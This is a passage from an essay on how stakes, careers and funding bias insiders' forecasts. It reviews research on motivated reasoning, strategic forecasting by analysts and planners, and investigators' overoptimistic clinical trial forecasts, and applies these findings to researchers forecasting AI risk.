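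In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated that experiment and found a much smaller effect on the guesses, about 0.39 standard deviations. As in the original, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles from the start. But the difference in settlements was so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis, using the original result as its starting point, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the fall in settlements they observed. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, though its size may well be smaller than the original experiment suggested.

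Real negotiators choose their evidence as well as weigh it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. Both sides argued about pay by comparing their district with others, and each tended to pick comparisons that suited it, which is the reference class problem again. The study can't separate belief from tactics, though, because a negotiator may cite a convenient district without believing it is the fairest comparison.

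### Debaters

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) ran a larger experiment with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side were true, and that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

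Before the motions came out, debaters on the two sides believed the same things. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 points on which side would win in other debates. When they divided money between charities, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. After an hour of debate, they could list more opposing arguments than before, but the gap on the facts was still 5 points, and most of it remained the next day.

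At two of the competitions, adjudicators answered the same factual questions as the debaters. They knew the motion but had no side to argue, so their answers are close to a disinterested estimate. On average they gave 54.6% to the statements that favoured the motion, while its supporters gave 60.5% and its opponents 51.5%, so both sides had moved away from the adjudicators' estimate.

Schwardmann and colleagues found an effect about a fifth as large, in standard deviations, as in earlier laboratory experiments. They suggest that the laboratory effects are larger because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics that produce them. The effect also varied a good deal between motions. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

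The effects might be larger in a research field than among debaters, because a researcher's stake lasts for years rather than a morning. They could also be smaller, because a researcher can in principle publish a result against their own approach, while debaters must argue for their side whatever they think. Researchers and debaters are most alike in the work they do. Debaters who spent their preparation time finding arguments for one side seem not to have allowed for having looked mainly there, and a scientist who spends a decade on one method is in the same position.

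Experience helps only partly. Debaters with more years of practice showed a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the others, but no smaller gap on who would win. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, review a study of about 2,000 California trials in which lawyers and clients often turned down settlements better than what they got in court. Neither years of practice nor the rank of the lawyer's law school affected how often this happened. (Cases go to trial when somebody expects too much from it, so trials overstate the errors of lawyers in general.)

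Knowing about the bias may not help much either. Babcock and colleagues reported that warning disputants about it did not change their guesses or their chances of settling. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were not.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments that directly tested whether wanting an outcome makes people overestimate its probability, and called the evidence "surprisingly thin". Many studies had shown that people are optimistic, but few had varied how much people wanted an outcome while keeping everything else the same, and most of the careful ones found weak effects or none.

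The main exception was a card game in which participants knew how many cards in a deck were marked, and some would win money if the next card was marked. Those who stood to win were more likely to predict a marked card. But these predictions were yes-or-no guesses, and Krizan and Windschitl point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that desire affects guesses and probability judgments differently. If half the cards are marked, a person can guess "marked" out of hope while still believing the chance is 50%. Similarly, a researcher who says a project will succeed may have chosen the answer they hope for without overestimating the project's chances.

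*Hope Over Experience* (Massey and colleagues, 2011) tested how desire affects predictions outside the laboratory. The researchers asked American football fans to predict games every week for a season and rewarded them for accuracy. Fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and comparisons across match-ups indicated that desire was the cause. They were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. The researchers had suggested that experience might help people tell strong teams from weak ones without making them less hopeful about their own, because knowing more also gives them reasons to hope. The insider in the Brier score example was skilled but biased in the same way.

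The review and the courtroom experiments may not conflict. A person who knows the number of marked cards has almost nothing to interpret, so on Kunda's account desire should have little effect on their probability estimate. A 27-page file of contradictory testimony gives a reader far more material for building a biased case. Also, most research on wishful thinking concerns events that people can't influence, whereas researchers can make their own success more likely by working hard. Still, the review is a good reason not to assume that people's judgment is distorted just because they have a stake in the answer.

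### A model of belief with a stake

Economists describe a biased belief as a compromise between the benefits of holding it and the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, b the probability that a person comes to believe, s the value to them of a higher belief, and k the cost of being wrong. Suppose the person ends up, without planning it, with the belief that maximises

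s·b − (k/2)(b − p)²

The first term rises steadily with b. The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the error, as the Brier score does. If the true probability is p and someone forecasts b, their expected Brier score is p(b − 1)² + (1 − p)b², which equals (b − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast doesn't affect p(1 − p), so the bias adds exactly (b − p)² to the score.

At the maximum, a slightly higher b adds as much benefit as cost. The benefit grows at rate s and the cost at rate k(b − p), so

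b = p + s/k

The gap between a person's belief and the estimate the evidence supports, p, equals their stake in the answer, s, divided by the penalty for being wrong. If the person prefers a low number, s is negative and their belief falls below p.

Feedback affects k. Suppose k = j + qc, where q is the chance that the outcome arrives and somebody checks the forecast, c is the penalty if they do, and j is the discomfort of believing something one can't justify. I include j to represent Kunda's limit, since without it a person who expected no check would believe anything they liked. For the researchers whose evidence supports a 40% chance of success, let s = 0.03, j = 0.1 and c = 1.

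| Chance that anyone checks | k | Gap | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 30 points | 70% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 15 points | 55% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 5 points | 45% |
| 100% | 1.1 | 3 points | 43% |

The second row matches the drift in the earlier example. Going from almost no checking to some produces most of the improvement, and a small gap remains even when checking is certain.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker developed this last point into a fuller theory. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good things but make worse decisions if they are too hopeful, and the best compromise almost always includes some optimism. With k at 0.2, raising the belief from 40% to 41% brings a benefit of 0.0003 and a loss of only 0.00001, so a small initial departure from the evidence does very little harm. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole consider other reasons a belief might be valuable, including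 that it can motivate effort and help people persuade others. Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for the effect on persuasion, because debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side earned higher scores.

The same experiment tested the model's main prediction, that the gap shrinks when people lose more by being wrong. At two of the competitions, the prize for an accurate answer was sometimes €5 and sometimes €50. If k consisted only of the prize, the larger one should have cut the gap on factual beliefs from 7.5 points to less than 1. With the €50 prize, it was about 8 points. The gap on which side would win fell from 9 points to 5, but that could be chance. Stark and Milyavsky cite a similar result from a mock criminal case, where offering €100 for an accurate prediction didn't reduce students' bias towards their own side.

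These results count against the idea that people adjust their bias whenever the consequences of being wrong change, but they are less clear evidence against feedback in general. Debaters saw the size of the prize beside each question only after they had spent 15 minutes collecting arguments, and Kunda's review suggests that a reason to be accurate does little good by then. The football fans got feedback early and often, but they lost very little by predicting wrongly. For a research field, the model suggests that checks work best if members know about them before they start and lose something by being wrong. None of these experiments tested that combination over years.

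### Groups, theories and pride

So far the stake has mostly been money or victory, but Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people also protect their standing in groups that matter to them. He called this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they can lose friends over the wrong opinion. In the model, that person has a large s and a tiny k, so it isn't surprising if they believe what their friends believe.

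People who identify with different groups can disagree even about what they see. In an experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did. But the students had chosen their universities and may have differed in other ways. In a 2026 experiment that Herd reports, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski avoided this problem by falsely telling people that a personality test had matched them to a particular nation, which the researchers had chosen at random. The supposed match slightly but reliably biased how participants judged information about that nation. Friendships built over a career are presumably a stronger attachment than a fake test result, but researchers can't test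 their effect in the same way because they can't assign careers at random.

Kahan and colleagues also proposed that skill with numbers makes the problem worse. They asked people what a table of results implied. The right answer required comparing proportions, and the raw counts suggested the wrong one. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream. But when the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, they did much better only if the right answer suited their politics, so the most skilled people disagreed most. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy".

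According to Herd, findings that knowledge increases bias have not replicated. If they held generally, expert forecasts would suffer, because experts would be the best at defending their errors. Herd adds that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce the bias either, since they help people both to correct mistakes and to defend them. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable participants were more biased than the rest, but they also held stronger beliefs, so their knowledge may not have been the reason. Insiders' expertise is therefore no reason to expect more or less motivated reasoning from them than from other people.

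Researchers can also become attached to a theory, which is called research allegiance in studies of psychotherapy. A person who invented a method has spent years explaining why it works and would lose much of their reputation if it didn't. The debaters formed a much weaker attachment in 15 minutes, but it had a larger effect on their beliefs about the facts than their politics had. Debaters who had to argue for a motion were 7.2 points more favourable to it on the facts, while those whose political leanings fitted it were 4.6 points more favourable. However, most of the debaters had fairly similar politics, which would make the effect of politics look smaller than it is elsewhere.

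Pride can also draw people to pessimism. Herd mentions people who think of themselves as farsighted or willing to face doom. In a group that admires these traits, a grim forecast brings respect and a cheerful one looks naive. But the same person may also hope for a good future. Alignment researchers have motives that could bias their forecasts either way, so an observer who knows all these motives still may not know which way a forecast will move.

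### Counting colleagues twice

Members of a field also learn from one another, and Herd describes how this can make them overconfident even if nobody wants a particular answer. Suppose Ann has evidence that doubles the odds of a claim, which takes her from 50% to 67%. Ben has no evidence, but he trusts Ann and also says 67%. Carol hears both, assumes they reached their views separately, and doubles the odds twice, which takes her to 80%. If ten people had repeated Ann's opinion, a newcomer who treated them as independent would be 99.9% sure based on one person's evidence.

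Deferring to a better-informed colleague is usually sensible, but people who see Ben's public estimate can't tell that he took it from Ann. Herd suggests that people state two figures, one based on their own reasoning and one that also draws on other people's, though few do. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, when people could see one another's guesses, their guesses became more similar and they grew more confident, but they were no more accurate.

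A stake can make the double counting worse by affecting whom people trust. If members of a field trust colleagues more when those colleagues agree with them, they will take in more opinions that match their own. The evidence that this happens is indirect. Herd cites a meta-analysis in which a source's credibility explained 6.5% of the variation in how people rated its evidence in experiments, and 25% in surveys about real sources. The survey figure is higher partly because people like sources who agree with them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

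Forecasts in a small field are especially unlikely to be independent, because its members read the same few papers and attend the same conferences. Agreement among fifty researchers may reflect fifty separate judgments or only three or four, and an average of their forecasts doesn't show which.

### Different priors can produce the same data

The oldest objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people may reach convenient conclusions without being motivated to. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every study in this way. For example, a student who expects to do well may blame a bad mark on an unfair exam because, given the student's record, that is the more likely explanation.

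Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised a similar objection to political experiments. Researchers often show Democrats and Republicans the same study, find that each group rates it more highly when it suits its party, and conclude that party loyalty biased the ratings. But the two groups also started with different beliefs about the subject, and a reasonable person uses prior beliefs to judge whether a study is sound.

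People with different prior beliefs can disagree about a study's quality even if none of them cares what the answer is. Suppose any study is equally likely to be sound, in which case it reports the truth, or worthless, in which case it reports a coin flip. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that a treatment works, Bob thinks there is a 20% chance, and neither cares which of them is right. A new study reports that the treatment works. By Bayes' rule, Alice should give the study a 62% chance of being sound, or 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), and Bob should give it 29%, or 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5). An experimenter might accuse both of bias because of these ratings. Yet both should also become more confident that the treatment works, with Alice moving to 92% and Bob to 43%.

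According to Herd, Andrew Little (2025) proved that when researchers know only a proxy for people's motives, such as their party, and don't know their prior beliefs, someone with no motives and different priors could always have given the same answers. No amount of such data can distinguish the two. Herd replies that these priors sometimes have to be rather strange, and that it seems wrong to call people fully rational if their conclusions depend on whose arguments they happened to hear first. Priors may also come from earlier motivated reasoning.

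Some experiments avoid this objection. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs as well as their preferences and found that each separately affected how they rated a study's methods. The courtroom and debating experiments go further by assigning sides at random, so both sides have the same priors on average. But being assigned a side gives people a task as well as a stake. The debaters may have changed their minds because they spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side and forgot to allow for that, whether or not they wanted those arguments to be true. The reader of a forecast gets a distorted result either way, but if the one-sided search is the cause, removing the researchers' financial interest would not fix it.

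Nobody assigns the sides in a real research field, so when two alignment researchers look at the same experiment and one finds it reassuring while the other finds it flawed, their priors could explain the disagreement as well as their interests could. If they held those priors before they joined, any resulting distortion comes from selection and would remain even if both became financially independent. A forecast that changed soon after someone changed employers, with no new evidence in between, would be stronger evidence that interests played a role, but only after ruling out that the person had changed their mind first and moved because of it.

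## How careers and funding change what members say

A member of a field can believe one thing and publish another. In the worked example, members believed the chance of serious harm was 42% and published 50%. They needn't have lied outright, because someone whose honest range runs from 30% to 55% can choose which end to mention. Since motivated reasoning and strategic reporting can produce the same published number, economists have studied strategic reporting separately, using models in which forecasters form their beliefs rationally but may misreport them.

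### Forecasters who want to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, built two models of this kind. In both, everyone knows a consensus forecast μ, and each forecaster also has a private signal s, such as the results of their own unpublished experiments. Let ν be the precision of the consensus and τ the precision of the signal, where precision means one divided by the variance. An honest forecaster reports the average of the two, weighted by precision:

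h = (τ × s + ν × μ) / (τ + ν)

Suppose the consensus is that a field will need 20 years to solve its problem, and one researcher's own results suggest 10. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 5 years, the researcher should weight them equally, and the honest forecast is 15 years.

Now suppose the researcher mainly wants a reputation for being well informed. Everyone had the consensus, so the audience will judge the researcher by the private signal. An audience that trusts the researcher can work backwards from a forecast of 15 to a signal of 10. But the researcher expects the true answer to be about 15, so a signal of 10 will probably turn out to be about 5 years off. A signal of 15 would look better. An honest person with that signal would have said 17.5, so the researcher says 17.5. The general formula squares the weight on the private signal:

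d = w² × s + (1 − w²) × μ, where w = τ / (τ + ν)

With w at one half, w² is one quarter, so the forecast moves only a quarter of the way from 20 to 10.

A sophisticated audience would allow for the shading, but forecasters still wouldn't report honestly. Under any rule that let the audience work out a forecaster's exact signal, the forecaster would gain by pretending to have had a different one. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts must therefore lose some information. In one stable outcome, forecasters can credibly say only whether they expect more or less than the consensus, so their forecasts are vague, though unbiased on average. In the example, a rational listener who heard "sooner" would expect 17.2 years, and one who heard "later" would expect 22.8, however strong the researcher's evidence was.

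### Forecasters who compete for a prize

In the second model, a very large number of forecasters compete for a prize for accuracy, as in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting contests, and those who are exactly right share it. Because most forecasters stay fairly near the consensus, someone who correctly predicts a surprising outcome shares the prize with fewer people. Shifting an honest forecast slightly away from the consensus barely lowers the chance of being right, since a bell curve is flat at its peak, but even a small shift reduces the competition.

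Suppose everyone puts weight C on their own signal and 1 − C on the consensus. A forecaster choosing the number c wants to maximise the chance that c is right, divided by the share of rivals who would also say c if it were. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that ratio is

−(τ + ν)(c − h)²/2 + τ(1 − C)²(c − μ)²/(2C²)

The first term penalises distance from the honest forecast h, and the second rewards distance from the consensus μ. At the maximum the two effects balance. If the forecaster also uses weight C, like everyone else, the balance reduces to (1 − C)τ = C²ν, which gives

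C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

With equal precisions, C is 0.62, and the researcher says 13.8 years.

| What the researcher wants | Weight on own signal | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 50% | 15 years |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 25% | 17.5 years |
| To win the contest | 62% | 13.8 years |

Most studies of professional forecasters fit the contest model better. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that stock analysts exaggerate, since their forecasts tend to be too high when they are above what public information suggests. The same person can also have both motives. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the models and found that forecasters tell the truth only if the two motives happen to cancel exactly.

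### Which model a young field resembles

A doctoral student looking for a first job roughly fits the first model. Both the student and senior colleagues are trying to work out how good the student's judgement is, and an unusual forecast looks like a mistake. A researcher competing for a newspaper interview, a book contract or the only large grant of the year is closer to the second model, because coming second brings little reward.

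Established researchers may exaggerate even without a contest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's first model, forecasters don't know how able they are. If they do know, the able ones will depart from the consensus more often because they have better private information, so a bold forecast becomes a way to look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones, and older fund managers followed bolder strategies. In a young field, newcomers may therefore repeat the usual figure while a few famous members depart from it.

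The consensus that a cautious speaker moves towards also depends on the audience. At a field's own conference, the speaker adjusts a forecast towards the members' average. In front of a parliamentary committee, the same speaker may adjust it towards what the politicians already think, which could be far lower. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper on experts' reputations, describes active selection by the people who receive the advice as one force that can undo this adjustment.

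Both models assume that the outcome will become known, that the forecast can't change it, and that the forecaster doesn't care what anyone does with the forecast. All three assumptions fail for a safety researcher forecasting a catastrophe. Without a known outcome, audiences can only compare a forecast with what they already believe, so forecasters are pulled more strongly towards the consensus. Forecasters can still compete for attention, because journalists can quote the boldest forecast as soon as someone makes it.

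### Misreporting in the laboratory

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational model with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball had a shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour to an evaluator, who then learned the core's colour. Half the time the ball came from an urn where shell and core always matched, and half the time from one where the shell's colour gave no information about the core. Neither player knew which urn it came from. The evaluator estimated the chance that the reporter's information was good, and the reporter earned money in proportion to that estimate.

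Before seeing the ball, reporters chose either to report the true colour of its shell or to say "blue" whatever the colour. Blue was the consensus because either six or eight of every ten cores were blue. If six are blue, a core under an orange shell has a 67% chance of being orange, and a reporter facing a trusting evaluator does best by telling the truth. If eight are blue, a core under an orange shell still has a 57% chance of being blue, and the reporter does better by saying "blue".

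Practised reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but about half of the plans were untruthful even with six, where telling the truth earned slightly more given how the evaluators actually behaved. People also varied more than the theory allows. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both settings, 30% mostly told the truth in both, and only 15% switched between settings as the model predicts.

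Evaluators made the problem worse by giving reporters credit for agreeing with the likely answer. Reporters said "blue" dishonestly more often when there were eight blue cores than when there were six, so a correct "blue" should have counted for less with eight. Instead, evaluators rated reporters 26 points higher for a correct "blue" than for an incorrect one with eight blue cores, compared with 19 points higher with six. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as honest, reporters in the setting with six blue cores learned to tell the truth.

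In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani concludes that firms should trust experts more when what they are forecasting is more uncertain. This ought to favour young fields, where experts have no strong consensus to fall back on. But the evaluators saw a core after every report, and a young field may wait decades for comparable evidence.

### Promotions for optimists

Employers reward more than accuracy. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 stock analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they recorded which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

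Hong and Kubik found that extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But after controlling for accuracy, they found that analysts whose earnings forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. They attribute this to optimists helping to sell shares, which brings the brokerage trading commissions and investment-banking business.

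The pattern was stronger where the brokerage had more to gain. When an analyst's employer had underwritten a company's shares (sold them to investors on the company's behalf), the analyst's moves down the hierarchy depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less in the stock boom of 1996–2000 than in the decade before it. Hong and Kubik mention Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst who relied on valuation models and couldn't accept the numbers that technology companies gave him. He left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who readily accepted them.

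The analysts may still have believed what they said. A brokerage that promotes optimists will promote sincere ones too, and analysts tend to cover companies they already like, so some were sincere optimists from the start. But honest analysts could see that voicing doubts might hurt their careers.

### Comparing what people tell two audiences

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a way to distinguish sincerely optimistic analysts from strategic ones. Analysts publish both a recommendation, such as "buy", and a forecast of the company's earnings. Small investors tend to follow recommendations literally, while large investors discount them. Large investors pay closer attention to the earnings forecasts, which they can check against the company's accounts within months. Company managers like a favourable recommendation but often prefer a low earnings forecast, because it is easier to beat.

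An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both recommendations and forecasts, while a strategic analyst should issue a very positive recommendation for small investors and a restrained forecast for large ones. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same stock on the same day, measuring each against the consensus.

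Analysts with no underwriting tie to a company made slightly more optimistic earnings forecasts when they gave it a better recommendation, though the link was small enough to be chance. Analysts whose bank had recently underwritten the company's shares made more pessimistic forecasts when they gave a better recommendation, which is hard to explain as sincere enthusiasm.

By this measure, more than half of all analysts distorted strategically. But the measure compares two noisy numbers, so many gaps in the suspicious direction would appear by chance. The persistence of the behaviour is better evidence. Analysts who had shown the pattern for a stock had a 62% probability of showing it again the next time, compared with 49% for those who hadn't. When Malmendier and Shanthikumar also counted old recommendations that analysts had left standing while updating their forecasts, the figures were 75%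 and 34%. Past behaviour predicted future behaviour about equally well for analysts with and without an underwriting tie, so a list of declared conflicts of interest would have missed many of the people involved.

The method shows that the two statements conflict, but it can't show which is closer to what the analyst believes, since the low forecast may be a favour to the company's managers. It could still be useful in a research field, for example to compare a laboratory's grant applications with its members' remarks at specialist workshops, or a company's press releases with its researchers' private bets. Differences in emphasis would be normal, but if the people who wrote the most enthusiastic applications were also the most doubtful among colleagues, the field would show the same pattern as the underwriters' analysts.

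### Deliberately wrong project forecasts

Builders of railways and bridges have an even simpler motive to distort forecasts, because a project with an honest budget may never start. In July 2003, Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that executives' forecasts fail largely because executives are sincerely overoptimistic, and recommended the outside view as a cure. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, which he and his colleagues called the Machiavelli factor.

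Flyvbjerg's main argument was that transport forecasters hadn't learned in seventy years, even though they were specialists and organisations often brought them in from outside. He reasoned that sincere people eventually notice their mistakes, but people who face strong pressure to produce optimistic forecasts, and small penalties for doing so, have no reason to change. He and his colleagues tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations. They found that the political one fitted best, and interviews with forecasters supported it.

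Planners' failure to learn from past errors is weaker evidence of deception than Flyvbjerg suggests. The football fans had no one to deceive, and they didn't learn from a season of results either. A planner may see only a few large projects finish in a career. Honest planners would also produce the same record if governments tend to build whichever proposal looks cheapest. The interviews are harder to explain without deception, since forecasters have little to gain by confessing to manipulation.

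People who deceive themselves should welcome a method that corrects their errors, but those who inflate a forecast on purpose already know it is wrong, and a better method will only hinder them.

### Promises that harden into requirements

Unlike a railway planner, who needs one approval, a new research field needs continuing support from many people at once. Research known as the sociology of expectations studies how forecasts help a field get that support. It treats a forecast more as a way to attract money, recruits and allies now than as a description of the future.

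Harro van Lente and Arie Rip did much of the early work. As Brown and Michael summarise van Lente's account, a technological promise can attract attention, guide people's efforts and justify what they do, much like an unwritten contract. If enough people accept that a technology can do something, they start planning on the assumption that it will. Researchers who made the promise must then deliver, and their competitors must explain why they aren't working on it. This is how the vague promises in the nanotechnology cycle turned into specific demands.

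Funding rules can make researchers repeat a field's promises. Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, argues that this has happened with climate projections. Funders increasingly expect researchers in health, farming and fisheries to include the future climate in their studies, and some reject proposals that leave it out. Climate models are good at predicting global trends over many decades but much less reliable for rainfall in one region over the next 10–20 years, which is often what a health or crop study needs. Winsberg argues that researchers include such projections anyway because funders require them.

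Winsberg's evidence is uneven. Several of the programmes he lists only encourage or invite work on climate, and a requirement to consider climate doesn't force anyone to use a bad model. But his argument matters to anyone who counts researchers' opinions. When applicants have to explain on a form how their project will contribute to some expected future, they will describe that future, so their agreement is evidence of what the form required.

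### Public promises and private doubts

Brown and Michael, who studied animal-to-human transplants, proposed that in general, the more uncertain a field is, the more it needs bold promises. A new treatment has to draw some hospitals, suppliers, regulators and patients away from the established treatment they depend on. Saying that the new one might or might not work in thirty years gives them little reason to switch. So the forecasts are most confident where the evidence is weakest, while scientists may voice their doubts in private.

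The people Brown and Michael interviewed could explain, with hindsight, how this had happened in xenotransplantation. A drug company expected a huge market for medicines that stop the body rejecting organs. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the treatment until they learned about the obstacles. A government regulator recalled that its committee had included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone expected whole organs rather than transplanted brain cells. Brown and Michael add that the people who make the promises are often not the people harmed when the promises fail. An entrepreneur gains when early hopes raise the share price, and can move to another field before investors and patients learn that the hopes were false.

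Their evidence for private doubt is weaker. They call their material a small snapshot, and most of it comes from people looking back after the failure, when doubt was easy to express. One surgeon said that he and many colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul", which sounds like a sincere mistake. If most people in the field believed the promises, then selection and motivated reasoning caused the distortion, and members hid fewer doubts than the rule implies.

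Interviews from a field that was still hopeful give better evidence. For *The trouble with brain-imaging*, Fitzgerald (2014) interviewed 37 people in British autism neuroscience in 2010 and 2011, mostly researchers with a few funders. Many hoped that brain scans would reveal a biological marker of autism and lead to earlier diagnosis. But the interviews also showed strong disappointment and unease about the field's methods and assumptions, and the same researcher could express both hope and doubt. Fitzgerald argues that sociologists have paid too much attention to hype and too little to low expectations, which may even help scientists carry on in a field whose object nobody can yet define.

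Confidential interviews show that a promising field can be full of people who know its weaknesses, and that its publicity is a poor guide to what they think. The interviews don't show whether scientists admit such doubts to the public or their funders. Scientists can also benefit from sounding modest, so a gloomy statement isn't necessarily sincere.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related pattern while studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. Engineers who built and tested the systems were uncertain about the official accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Committed users, who saw the figures but not the problems behind them, were more certain. Opponents were also uncertain, often because they preferred a rival weapon. Barry Goldwater, a long-standing sceptic of missiles, made their supposed accuracy an issue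 in his 1964 presidential campaign.

On a graph with distance from the laboratory along the bottom and uncertainty up the side, the line starts high, dips for the users and rises again for the opponents. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described the makers' end of it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". (She relies on them all the same.)

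Scientists who work close to the laboratory make bold promises, which seems to conflict with the pattern that they are less certain than the people who use their results. Brown and Michael answer that one scientist can be in both positions. At the bench, a researcher sees the failed experiments and is uncertain. When raising money, the same person uses the results as an investor or a minister would, and speaks with a user's confidence. Brown and Michael don't think the scientist need feel any contradiction. If they are right, the question of whether scientists "really" believe their promises may not have one answer, and it would be more useful to record whom they were talking to.

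The trough also changes over time. In xenotransplantation, it narrowed as users who had been confident in the early 1990s learned about the obstacles and became doubtful too.

In 2005, Myanna Lahsen challenged the idea that a model's makers are its best judges, after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Different groups build different parts of a climate model, and many people who build one part use the others, so it was hard to say who counted as a maker. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' flaws.

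Lahsen's finding makes the trough less useful for deciding whom to believe. Someone who develops a method for making AI systems safe may know its weaknesses better than anyone, or may have stopped seeing them. A colleague who has tried the method on a different system could be a better judge of it, even though that colleague would be nearer the bottom of MacKenzie's trough.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

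A promise that wins funding can help to make itself true. The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers adopted it as a target. Doubts can also be self-fulfilling. Brown and Michael point out that when the Roslin researcher predicted that stem cells would hit the same obstacles as animal organs, the prediction itself made it harder for supporters of stem cells to win allies.

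This makes it hard to say what an honest forecast would be. Suppose a field has a 10% chance of success without a large grant and a 50% chance with one, and a government will fund any field that it thinks has at least a 30% chance. If the government believes whatever researchers say, a forecast of 10% is correct because they get no grant, and a forecast of 50% is also correct because they get one. Even a person with no stake couldn't choose between the two on grounds of accuracy. But believing a forecast doesn't always make it correct. Researchers who said 80% would get the same grant and be 30 points too high. Xenotransplantation, for example, got funding, but the money didn't stop patients' immune systems from rejecting the transplants.

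A warning can make itself less likely to come true by prompting people to act. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts, and each percentage point in a forecast that people believe lowers that chance by half a point. A forecaster who wants to be right should say 40%, because that forecast lowers the chance to 40%. A forecast of 60%, which would be correct if people ignored it, lowers the chance to 30% and then looks exaggerated. Someone who cares only about preventing the disaster should say 100%, which lowers the chance to 10%. That person will very probably look foolish and find it harder to persuade people next time.

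A warning can also discourage the action that would have prevented the harm. Winsberg's example is health studies that assume wildfire smoke will get worse. Readers may conclude that only radical cuts in global emissions could help, and overlook controlled burning, which clears the fuel for large fires and can reduce smoke locally. Winsberg doesn't measure how often this happens. A forecast that alignment is nearly hopeless could have the same effect if it persuaded able people to work on something else.

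Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the problem arises even for analysts who don't want to influence anyone. If forecasts affect the share price they are predicting, honest analysts have to predict what other analysts will say and how the market will react, as well as what the company is worth.

Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by stating what response to the risk they assume. In the poll at the Harvard event, for example, respondents were asked for the chance of catastrophe if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The answer is clearer than a plain probability, but nobody can score it if governments do impede the companies. If a decade then passes without a catastrophe, forecasters with a stake can say that their warnings worked, and their critics can say that there was never any danger.

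## Insiders' forecasts checked against outcomes in medicine and social science

Clinical trials are useful for checking insiders' forecasts. Researchers usually register a trial publicly before they recruit anyone, stating how many patients they want and when they expect to finish. The same record later shows how many they enrolled and how long the trial took.

### Investigators forecasting their own trials

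Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 trials soon after the trials were registered, between 2013 and 2017. Of these investigators, 740 gave forecasts. Each stated the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit its full target of patients, and that it would close by the registered date. Benjamin and colleagues stopped collecting data in June 2019 and compared the forecasts with the outcomes they had found.

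| | Significant benefit | Full recruitment | Closing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
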